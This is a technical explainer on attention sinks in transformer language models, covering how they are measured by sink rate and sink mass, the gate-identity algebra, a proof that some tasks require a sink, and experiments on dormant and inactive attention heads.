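# What attention sinks do in transformer models

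## What an attention sink is and how it is measured

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content explains. Sinks occur in transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models. The sink is usually the first token of the input, which in many models only marks the beginning of the text. It can receive more than half of all the attention in a model. Researchers use the term for both the token (also called a "sink token") and the pattern of attention it causes. Transformers compute attention in many small units called attention heads. A sink head is an attention head that gives most of its attention to a sink token on most inputs.

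People often read attention weights as a record of which words a model used, and a sink distorts that record. Engineers who compress models or run them on very long texts also have to deal with sinks.

### Attention, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Many models also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to every token's vector, one from an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and one from a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The running sum of a token's initial vector and these updates is called the residual stream, and its value at a given depth is the token's hidden state.

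An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that token. Comparing the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$ gives a score $s_{ij}$. The head turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

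Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors and $o_i$ is the head's output for token $i$. The middle expression is the softmax, which makes all weights positive and makes each query's weights sum to one. The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The mask is needed because a model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to it.

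In a sequence of three tokens, BOS, "cats" and "sleep", the query of "sleep" might score 4 against BOS, 1 against "cats" and 0 against itself. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so the attention weights are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 after rounding. If the tokens' values are (0.1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3), the output is about (0.19, 0.10). BOS receives 94% of the attention but contributes only about half of the first number and none of the second.

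Subtracting 10 from all three scores leaves the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A head whose query matches none of the available keys therefore still assigns attention weights that sum to 1. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head, whatever the text.

Two more parts come up often in work on sinks. One is normalisation. Before each block, most current models rescale the hidden state $h$, commonly with RMSNorm, which divides it by the root mean square of its $n$ entries and multiplies the result by a learned gain $g$:

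$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} h_c^2}}$$

Doubling all the entries of $h$ changes nothing, but a single enormous entry pushes all the others towards zero. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. The other part is the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory so the software doesn't have to recompute them as the model writes each new token. The cache grows with the text, which gives engineers a reason to delete entries from it.

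### How the sink got its name

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues noticed the pattern in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), four years before it was named an attention sink. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a language model without a causal mask. Each passage contained two separator tokens that marked where a paragraph ended. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to these two tokens, compared with about 1/64 if it had been split evenly over 128 tokens.

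Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to a separator as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, when the head's function does not apply. In one head, for example, objects attend to their verbs, and words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. A gradient-based estimate also indicated that changing the amount of attention to separators would hardly change BERT's output. The separators do not appear to collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because their own attention should then have spread over the whole passage, but more than 90% of it stayed on the separators.

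Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that does have a causal mask. On average, 57% of its attention went to the first token of a sentence, and in some heads over 97% did. They called this "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis.

The term "sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023). They noticed the pattern because models broke down once the first tokens dropped out of the cache. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the model still attended heavily to those positions, so position seemed to matter more than meaning. They explain that softmax forces a head to put its attention somewhere, and that training easily settles on the first token because it is available to every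 later query.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an attention sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little to the meaning or the task. A large share of attention is therefore not enough to make a token a sink. For example, a person's name may warrant all the attention it receives if fifty later words refer to that person. The common metrics leave out contribution, which is much harder to measure than attention.

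### Which tokens become sinks

In language models with a causal mask, the first token is the main sink, and punctuation or words with little meaning are sometimes sinks too. Many of these tokens also have massive activations, which are single entries of the hidden state that are far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive when its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B the largest reached about 2,600 against a median of 0.2, and a short sentence had at most four among some 40,000 entries. They occurred in two fixed channels (positions in the vector), on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B had them only on the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also had them on words such as "and" and "of".

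Other sinks last for only some of the model's layers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens other than BOS that become sinks in the middle layers, where the BOS sink is weakest, and remain sinks for 2 to 22 layers.

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They have no causal mask, so every query can attend to every patch. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, the sinks tend to be patches of plain background. Models that combine images with text have both text and image sinks. The text sink comes from their language model, and *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that irrelevant image tokens with high attention carry massive activations in the same channels as the BOS token.

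*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of the content condition in its criterion. It counts an image token as a sink if the token receives at least 100 times the average attention per image token and lies outside the object that the question is about. In seven of ten models, these sinks received between about a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image. The language model seems to matter most, because InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and their sinks received 2% and 24% of that attention, respectively. In all seven models, the image sinks' keys pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's key. When Zhang and colleagues copied the text sink's key onto eight random image tokens in four of these models, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention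 on the image.

The first token is a sink in some robot controllers too. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) found that in a model that turns images and instructions into movements, BOS drew more attention than either the image or the instruction in 12 of the 18 layers. By contrast, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, the first position was the strongest sink in fewer than 0.1% of cases, so researchers have to look for sinks again at each layer and step. According to the survey, sinks also change position during generation in language models that generate text by diffusion.

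### Sink rate and sink mass

Two numbers dominate the literature on language models. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the sink rate. For head $h$ in layer $l$ they average the attention that all $T$ tokens of an input give to the first one, and then count the heads whose average exceeds a cut-off $\varepsilon$:

$$\alpha^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{l,h}_{i1}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\left(\alpha^{l,h} > \varepsilon\right)$$

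$L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and the last term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and inputs of 64 tokens, the rate was 77% in GPT2-XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. Replacing the text with random tokens lowered the LLaMA3-8B rate only to 91%, which is good evidence that the sink depends little on the content of the text. When the input was one token repeated 64 times, the rate fell to zero in both LLaMA models, because all positions then have the same hidden state and none can stand out.

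The sink mass skips the counting and averages the attention directly. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, write it as

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{LH(T-1)}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=2}^{T} A^{l,h}_{i1}$$

They start at the second token because the first always gives itself a weight of 1.

Sink mass and sink rate can give very different results. A model in which every head puts 0.31 of its attention on the first token has the same sink mass, 0.31, as one in which half the heads put 0.62 there and the other half put none. At the usual cut-off, however, the sink rate is 100% in the first model and 50% in the second. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) uses a third measure, how often the first token receives the most attention. In GPT-2 Medium, it did so for 76% of query-head pairs, while the sink mass was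 52%.

Gu and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.3 because it is fairly strict and not too sensitive to input length, though they concede that no principle determines the value. How much the choice matters depends on the model. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) found that nearly all heads in the BLOOM family put either almost none or more than 0.8 of their attention on the first token, so cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6 give nearly the same count. The choice mattered more in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), where Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues turned the sixteenth token into a sink by forcing it to attend only to itself. In Llama-2-7B, the sink rate for that token was 92% at a cut-off of 0.2, 84% at 0.3, 53% at 0.4 and 1% at 0.5.

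When the input is longer, a smaller attention weight can reflect a stronger preference for a token, because an even share is also smaller. Suppose a query can attend to 100 tokens and puts 0.30 of its attention on the first. An even split would give that token 0.01, so it gets 30 times an even share. If another query can attend to 800 tokens and puts 0.13 on the first, an even share is 0.00125, so the token gets 104 times that.

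Rizwan and colleagues trained a very small transformer whose sink mass was 0.316 on inputs of 96 tokens and 0.126 on inputs of 768. They report these values as about 30 and 97 times an even split. Those factors are too high because they take the even share to be one over the input length, which is correct only for the last query. Query $i$ sees $i$ tokens, so its even share is $1/i$. Averaged over all queries from the second on, the even share is about 0.044 for the shorter inputs and 0.008 for the longer ones, which lowers the factors to roughly 7 and 16. Sink mass relative to an even split still grows with length, but by less than reported.

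Very short inputs can cause heads to be wrongly counted as sinks. With 16 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly has an average of 0.21 on the first token under the formula of Gu and colleagues, so it would count as a sink head at a cut-off of 0.2. Kiya and colleagues saw high rates in this setting, on inputs of one repeated token that showed no sink at greater lengths. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) adapts the sink rate to Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without softmax attention, and uses samples of 16 tokens, so its results should not be compared with rates for transformers measured on 64 tokens.

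Criteria relative to an even share also have a problem with text length. One rule in the survey counts a token as a sink only if it receives a large multiple of the average token's total attention, for instance 1,000 times. The average token receives one unit in total, and a token can receive at most one unit per query, so under this rule a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens cannot contain a sink.

Kiya and colleagues also measured sink rates with the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in its usual place, without it, and with it swapped with the token at position 16. All measurements used 64-token inputs and a cut-off of 0.3.

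| Model | BOS first: position 1 | No BOS: position 1 | BOS at 16: position 1 | BOS at 16: position 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 92% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 3% | 17% | 64% |

In the two Llama models, the first token becomes a sink whatever it is, and BOS becomes one at any position. In Mistral-7B, the sink at position 1 depends mostly on BOS being there. The metric covers only position 1, so the 3% for Mistral without BOS doesn't rule out sinks at other positions. *House of Cards* (2024) found that the massive activations in Mistral-7B are on BOS when it is present and on the first full stop when it is not. The sink probably moves in the same way.

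Papers do not always distinguish the BOS token from the first position. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) uses "BOS-sink" for the first position, whatever token is there. In Llama-3.2-1B that is a true BOS token, but Qwen2.5 adds none by default, so its "BOS-sink" is the first word of the text or a formatting token from the chat template.

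## What the algebra shows: a sink is an off switch and a threshold

A head has to put all of its attention somewhere. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, attention on the sink adds almost nothing to the head's output, so a head that puts most of its attention there is in effect off. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the degree to which the head is off.

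### The gate identity

Take a query at position $i$ and let the first token be the sink. The score $s = s_{i1}$ that the query gives the sink before softmax is the sink logit. The weights of the other tokens add up to $1 - A_{i1}$. Dividing by this sum gives the weights that these tokens would have without the sink, and from them the output $\tilde{o}_i$ that the head would have:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i1}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=2}^{i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \tilde{o}_i = \sum_{j=2}^{i} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, v_j$$

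The head's actual output is then a mixture of the sink's value and $\tilde{o}_i$:

$$o_i = A_{i1}\, v_1 + (1 - A_{i1})\, \tilde{o}_i$$

So far this is exact. If $v_1$ is close to zero, the first term drops out and $o_i \approx G\,\tilde{o}_i$, where $G = 1 - A_{i1}$ is the implicit gate. To write $G$ in terms of scores, let LSE be the log-sum-exp of the other tokens' scores, which is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials:

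$$\text{LSE} = \ln \sum_{j=2}^{i} e^{s_{ij}}, \qquad G = \frac{e^{\text{LSE}}}{e^{\text{LSE}} + e^{s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{LSE} - s)}} = \text{sigmoid}(\text{LSE} - s)$$

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when LSE and $s$ are equal.

In the earlier example, the query of "sleep" scored 4 against BOS, 1 against "cats" and 0 against itself, so LSE is 1.31 and $G$ is 0.064. Without BOS the head's output would be (1.46, 1.54), which the gate reduces to (0.09, 0.10). The full output was (0.19, 0.10) because BOS has a small value, (0.1, 0). The approximation is least accurate when the gate is nearly closed, because the sink's value then has almost full weight and the other tokens contribute little. A dormant head with a small but nonzero sink value adds roughly the same vector at every position. With BOS as the sink, that vector is also the same for every text,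 since BOS attends only to itself. Later layers could learn to compensate for this constant vector. Fu and colleagues report values near zero for the first token in several models.

Some newer models, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, have an explicit sink logit. This is a learned number $b$ that enters the softmax denominator without belonging to any token:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

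The same steps give $G = \text{sigmoid}(\text{LSE} - b)$, where LSE now covers all tokens, including the first. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also prove this version in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* The formula is exact because $b$ has no value vector to neglect. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention quickly, returns LSE along with the output, so Fu and colleagues run it unchanged and multiply its output by $G$ afterwards.

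In ordinary attention, the sink logit is $s = q_i \cdot k_1 / \sqrt{d}$. The key of BOS is the same in every text, so apart from any effect of position, $s$ depends only on the query. The model can therefore make the head harder to open for some tokens than for others. The explicit sink logit $b$ is one number for all queries, so the query affects the gate only through LSE. Gated attention instead multiplies a head's output by a factor computed from the current token's hidden state. That factor does not depend on the other tokens' keys, so it cannot depend directly on whether a match is available.

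With several sinks, $G$ is one minus their total attention, and the log-sum-exp of their scores replaces $s$. Two sinks with a score of 7 each have the same effect as one with a score of 7.69. Fu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4 needs this version because its first token still receives substantial attention alongside the explicit sink logit. They also warn that punctuation tokens often gather information from the preceding text. Attention on such a token can change the output, so it should not count as switching the head off.

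Fu and colleagues compare the heads of a layer to a mixture of experts, a design in which a router decides how much each of several subnetworks contributes. They measure how active a head is by averaging $G$ over many tokens. The comparison is loose, because the gates of different heads do not compete with each other and the model computes every head regardless of its gate. A head with a high $G$ can still produce a small output if $\tilde{o}_i$ is small.

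### The sink logit as a threshold

The gate opens when LSE exceeds $s$. With $N$ tokens other than the sink, LSE is at least their highest score and at most $\ln N$ above it. If one token scores far above the rest, LSE is close to that token's score, so the gate opens when that score exceeds $s$. But many weak scores can also combine to produce a large LSE.

Suppose that the sink logit is 7, irrelevant tokens score 0 and a matching token scores 10.

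| Tokens other than the sink | LSE | $G$ | Attention on the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 irrelevant | 4.6 | 0.08 | – |
| 99 irrelevant, 1 match | 10.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 irrelevant | 9.2 | 0.90 | – |
| 9,999 irrelevant, 1 match | 10.4 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

With a hundred tokens, the head is almost off when no token matches and almost fully on when one does. With ten thousand, the irrelevant tokens alone raise $G$ to 0.90 and a match raises it only to 0.97, so the sink no longer keeps the head off when there is no match.

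The open gate lets through an average of the irrelevant tokens' values. If those values point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out and the output stays small. If they share a component, the head adds it to the residual stream whether or not it is useful.

More generally, suppose that the scores of the $N$ other tokens all follow the same distribution. The sum of their exponentials is then about $N$ times the average exponential, so

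$$\text{LSE} \approx \ln N + c, \qquad \frac{G}{1 - G} \approx N e^{c - s}$$

where $c$ is the logarithm of that average. Each doubling of the input adds 0.69 to LSE and doubles the odds $G/(1-G)$. In the example $c$ is 0, and the gate is half open at about 1,100 tokens. Variation in the scores lowers this number, because high scores count for much more than low ones. If the irrelevant scores followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, $c$ would be 2 and about 150 tokens would be enough.

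Gollapudi and colleagues describe the gate as closing when attention is diffuse, meaning many tokens contribute a little each. This is correct when the number of tokens is fixed and no score is high, but it fails at large $N$. Attention among the 10,000 irrelevant tokens in the table is as diffuse as possible, yet the gate is 90% open.

To keep $G$ constant as the input grows, the sink logit has to grow as $\ln N$ relative to the other scores. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens takes an increase of 4.6. A fixed $b$ cannot provide this increase, although the model could lower all the other scores instead. A query-dependent sink logit can rise with length if the query encodes how many tokens precede it. The query's component along the sink's key then has to grow with the logarithm of the position. Training can teach a model this relation only for the lengths in its training data, and the formula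 does not guarantee that it holds for longer inputs.

Gollapudi and colleagues tried a threshold that depends on length. They trained a small model to find the right document among many in its input, and added $\ln(N/128)$ to the explicit sink logit, where $N$ is the number of documents. This matches the rate of increase in the formula. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the model found the right one for 2.8% of web-search questions, compared with 0.2% without the threshold.

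The gain was so small because the gate multiplies the weights of the match and the irrelevant tokens by the same factor, so it cannot change their proportions. In the example, the match has 69% of the non-sink attention among 10,000 tokens but only 2% among a million. This fall in a relevant token's share is called attention dilution, and no choice of sink logit can reverse it.

In a trained model, the scores change as the input grows, so $\ln N$ alone does not determine how the LSE changes. When Gollapudi and colleagues went from 500 to 10,000 documents, the increase alone should have raised the LSE of the irrelevant documents by 3.0. In the retrieval heads of one layer, it fell by 2.6 instead, while the highest score in the correct document fell by 11.5. In this model, a document's keys hardly depend on the number of documents, so the queries must have changed.

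### A proof that some tasks require a sink

The gate identity shows that a sink can switch a head off. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that two other ways a head might output zero don't work on a simple artificial task. In one, the head attends to tokens whose values cancel out. In the other, it attends to an ordinary token whose value is zero.

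Each input in this task starts with BOS and contains one trigger token at a random position. Every token is a vector with at least five entries. Three of them mark whether the token is BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The rest hold random content drawn from a continuous distribution, except in BOS, where they are zero. The model must output the average of all tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger, when it reaches the trigger at position $j$, and zero everywhere else:

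$$y^{(j)} = \frac{1}{j-1} \sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)}, \qquad y^{(i)} = 0 \ \text{ for } i \ne j$$

For the input BOS, $a$, $b$, trigger $t$, $c$, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0, $(a+b+t)/3$ and 0. The task imitates heads in real models that act on a particular kind of token and otherwise attend to the sink.

Ran-Milo's main theorem covers a single softmax attention head without position encoding, feed-forward block or residual connection. Error here means the largest error over all inputs and positions. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model with error at most $\eta$ puts at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of its attention on BOS at all non-trigger positions, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. The result holds for any training method because it applies to every set of weights with low enough error.

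The proof starts at the BOS position, where the head can attend only to BOS and must output zero, so the value of BOS has to be close to zero. This is the condition behind the gate identity. Here it follows from the task, so Ran-Milo does not have to assume it.

Suppose that an ordinary token $z$ also receives a noticeable share of attention at a position where the output should be zero. To rule out cancellation, Ran-Milo considers very short inputs. In the input BOS, $z$, only $z$ could add anything substantial to the output, so its value times its attention weight must be close to zero. Adding more tokens can only lower a softmax weight, so this product stays close to zero in longer inputs. A similar argument with three tokens covers attention from one token to an earlier one. In both cases, the weight on $z$ is not small, so its value must be close to zero.

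This conflicts with the output required at the trigger. Because content is continuous, there are two such tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that differ in only one content entry. Place each of them between BOS and a trigger $t$. The correct outputs at the trigger are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$, which differ by $(z-z')/2$. But the values of BOS, $z$ and $z'$ are all close to zero, so in both cases the head's output is roughly a multiple of the value of $t$. Two multiples of one vector can differ only along that vector. Since there are at least two content entries, Ran-Milo can choose the entry in which $z$ and $z'$ differ so that the required difference points in another direction. The model then makes a substantial error, which contradicts the assumption that its error is tiny.

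The argument also covers positions after the trigger. Tokens there must give the trigger almost no attention, because its value is large. Ran-Milo can therefore move the trigger to the end of the input, which puts those tokens before it.

The argument uses only two properties of softmax: the weights on the tokens sum to at least some positive constant, and adding a token never raises the weight of another. Attention with an explicit sink logit lacks the first property, because its weights on the tokens can all approach zero at once.

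Ran-Milo proves a weaker result for models with several layers. When the trigger is at position 3 or later, at least one layer must have a non-trigger position that puts nearly all its attention on BOS, again on all but a small fraction of inputs. The theorem does not specify which layer, and the others may have no sink.

### Experiments with softmax and ReLU attention

Ran-Milo also shows that attention can do the task without a sink if it doesn't use softmax. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1. Here it also divides each score by the number of tokens so far, not counting BOS. With suitable model weights, a query that is not the trigger scores 0 against every token, so the head outputs exactly zero. The trigger's query scores 1 against every token except BOS, so after the division the head outputs exactly the required average. The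 division suits this task well because, without it, ReLU attention could not average over inputs of different lengths. Ran-Milo points out that softmax attention would still need a sink with similar scaling.

Ran-Milo then trained small models on 16-token inputs until the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01. A one-layer, one-head softmax model put nearly all of its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position. This pattern hardly varied over 1,000 test inputs with the trigger at position 8. A ReLU model with the same settings solved the task about as well with almost no attention on BOS.

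The larger models had residual connections and several heads per layer, which the theorems do not cover. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads, all four heads had strong sinks. In one with four layers of four heads, every layer had at least one head with a strong sink, but one head in the last layer put almost no attention on BOS. ReLU models of both sizes had no sinks.

These runs add to the proof because training produced sinks at errors much larger than those the guarantee covers. For the one-layer model with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the constants in the proof require an error below roughly 0.0001. The runs do not test the effect of length. If all other tokens have equal scores, BOS must outscore them by 7.3 to receive 99% of the attention when there are 15 of them, and by 13.8 when there are 9,999.

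### How far the proof applies to language models

The theorem assumes a task in which a head must output zero at most positions. Applying it to language models would require showing that predicting text also needs such heads. Ran-Milo cites heads in Gemma 7B and Llama 2-7B that behave similarly, but their existence does not show that a good language model must have them. A real model could also work well despite a small unwanted output, or cancel it with another head or a feed-forward block. The theorem therefore does not explain why over 90% of heads are sink heads in some models, and it does not rule out a softmax language model without sinks.

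The result for several layers becomes very weak in deep models. It requires the error to be below a bound that shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^D$, where $D$ is the number of layers. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 30 layers, the error must be below $10^{-30}$, which no trained model reaches. A better proof might allow a larger error.

Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, object to another assumption. Ran-Milo's argument works by moving pairs of tokens to positions 2 and 3, which assumes that any pair occurring later in an input can also occur there. This causes no problem in the artificial task. In a language model, however, the hidden state of a word late in a document reflects its position and the text before it, so the same state may never occur at position 3.

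Súkeník and colleagues prove a more general result that takes position into account. In their setting, the head must output zero at some tokens and copy an earlier token at the others. They assume that the value of BOS is zero and that the head preserves all the directions in which its inputs vary. They also assume that the hidden states in each input are either linearly independent or all on one side of a plane through the origin. Hidden states that meet either condition cannot average to zero. Because the head does not erase any of their directions, their values cannot average to zero either, so the head can output zero only by attending to BOS.

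These conditions are more realistic. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, Súkeník and colleagues found that the hidden states of all other tokens pointed away from the hidden state of BOS, so they all lie on one side of a plane. They also report that the condition on the value matrix holds in pretrained models. But the result concerns outputs of exactly zero. A matrix can preserve every direction and still shrink some so much that the output hardly matters, so a head might be almost off without a sink.

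A head may not need to output zero. If each token attends only to itself, no information moves between tokens, and the head acts like a small feed-forward block. Súkeník and colleagues call this diagonal attention. In GPT-2 Medium, 6% of heads had at least 40% of their attention on the token itself, compared with 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B.

They argue that sinks are more common because they need smaller weights, and training usually penalises large ones. To form a sink, a head only has to give one key a high score for every query, whereas diagonal attention requires it to match each query with a different key. With $T$ tokens after BOS and hidden states at right angles to each other, the penalty grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T+1}$ for a sink and to $T+1$ for diagonal attention, which makes it about ten times as large for diagonal attention at 100 tokens. When they trained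 single blocks on a copying task with more than 100 tokens, the penalty grew roughly as $T^{0.09}$ with a sink and as $T^{0.94}$ with diagonal attention. The comparison depends on the task, though, and diagonal attention can have the smaller penalty when its update is useful to later layers.

Whether a sink forms should therefore depend on the task as well as on softmax. Rizwan and colleagues found this dependence in models with about a million parameters, where changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink.

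## What measurements inside trained models show

If a sink works as an off switch in real models, its value vector should be small, and removing the heads that attend to it should do little harm to the model's performance. Both predictions hold for many heads, though whether the second holds depends heavily on the task.

### Small values on the first token

The first token's value vector is close to zero in many models with ordinary softmax attention. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its hidden state is much longer. This is possible because normalisation removes the length of the hidden state before a head computes keys and values from it.

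Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call the small value a "value-state drain". They measured the value after the head's output matrix, as it reaches the residual stream. In Llama 3.1-8B, BOS had a much smaller value than other tokens, both in a test sentence and on average over 128 short excerpts from Wikipedia. One head in the first layer already had this pattern. Full stops also had small values there, but not as small as BOS.

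The result is less clear for other sink tokens. OLMo-7B has no BOS token, and its heads often split their attention between the first token and a full stop. In the test sentence, both had small values in the layer that Guo and colleagues examined. But over the 128 excerpts, only the first token's value was much smaller than the rest. Attention on the full stop therefore doesn't switch a head off as completely.

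Even a small value could matter when its attention weight is large, so Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero in two Qwen3 models. They did this once in all heads and once in only the heads whose average attention on the first token exceeded 0.75. The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks, in percent, and the scores on two of them, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

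| Model and benchmark | Unchanged | Zeroed in all heads | Zeroed in strong sink heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average | 70.4 | 64.1 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 75.4 | 50.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, average | 66.9 | 65.9 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 79.1 | 74.7 | 79.1 |

In strong sink heads, zeroing the first token's value barely changes the averages, as the off-switch account predicts. Fu and colleagues also call the loss from zeroing it in all heads negligible, but the smaller model lost 25 points on MMLU. The first token must therefore contribute something useful in heads that attend to it less. The researchers changed the value after the model had filled its key-value cache, so the test could miss effects on tokens the model had already processed.

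### Heads that rest on some inputs and work on others

If a head attends to the sink by default when its function isn't needed, it should attend elsewhere when the input requires that function. Guo and colleagues first tested this on a task where they knew the head's function. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head to predict the next character. After most characters, the next one depended only on the current character, so the model didn't need attention. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the model had to repeat the character before the trigger.

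The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and was dormant elsewhere, attending mostly to BOS. When Guo and colleagues removed the head's output, predictions after triggers became worse than random guesses, while the other predictions were as good as before.

They then looked for similar heads in Llama 2-7B. Head 25 in layer 16 attends mainly to BOS on Wikipedia articles and to other tokens on computer code from GitHub. Setting its values to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia. This is better evidence than the attention pattern alone because it shows that the head has little effect on the model's predictions when it is dormant.

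Guo and colleagues chose this head because its behaviour is easy to interpret. Head 28 in the same layer shows the opposite tendency and is more dormant on code. Head 20 is also dormant on some inputs and active on others, but they found no difference between code and Wikipedia. They report that many heads depend on context in this way, but they don't give a count.

Gu and colleagues compared 17 kinds of text and found that the kind of text hardly affects the sink rate. This is compatible with individual heads switching between active and dormant depending on the text, because the sink rate counts sink heads without identifying them. If a head for code becomes dormant and a head for prose becomes active, the rate stays the same.

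### How many heads a model can do without

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to count the heads that contribute nothing on a given input. They call a head inactive if setting its output to zero does no harm, regardless of why it is inactive, so dormant heads are only one kind of inactive head.

They compared six criteria:

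- high average attention on the first token
- attention concentrated on few tokens
- a small value on the first token
- small values on average
- a small output at the last token
- a small output on average

Each criterion also had a version that divides a head's score by the average for its layer, making twelve criteria in total. For each question, the software scored all heads and zeroed the outputs of those past a cut-off before the model answered, so the set of zeroed heads could change from one question to the next.

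Across 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, an average of 12.2% of heads could be zeroed while MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. Using attention on the first token as the criterion for choosing heads identified only 4.6%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the shares were 21.4% and 10.0%. The larger figures are slightly overstated, because for each model they come from whichever of the other eleven criteria did best on the same questions. The most reliable criterion was a small average output relative to the layer. Using it saves no computation, since the model has to compute a head's output before it can be measured.

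Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that attention weights are a misleading sign of whether a head is inactive. Part of the mismatch arises because they measured attention only on the first token, whereas Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink and OLMo-2 uses two sinks. Prompt length also contributes. Their MMLU prompts contain five worked examples and run to about 3,000 tokens, which lowers the average attention on any one token. To select 15% of the heads in an OLMo-2 model, they had to set the cut-off for first-token attention at 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA. The MMLU cut-off admits heads that give more than 90% of their attention to other tokens.

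A further reason is that the size of a head's output does not depend on the gate alone. A head with a gate of 0.1 adds as much as one with a gate of 0.3 if its ungated output is three times as large. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected the roughly 10% of heads with the smallest outputs and the roughly 10% with the most attention on the first token. Fewer than a fifth of the heads in the first group were also in the second. Attention on the sink is therefore a poor way to rank heads by output, even in a model family where nearly all heads are sink heads.

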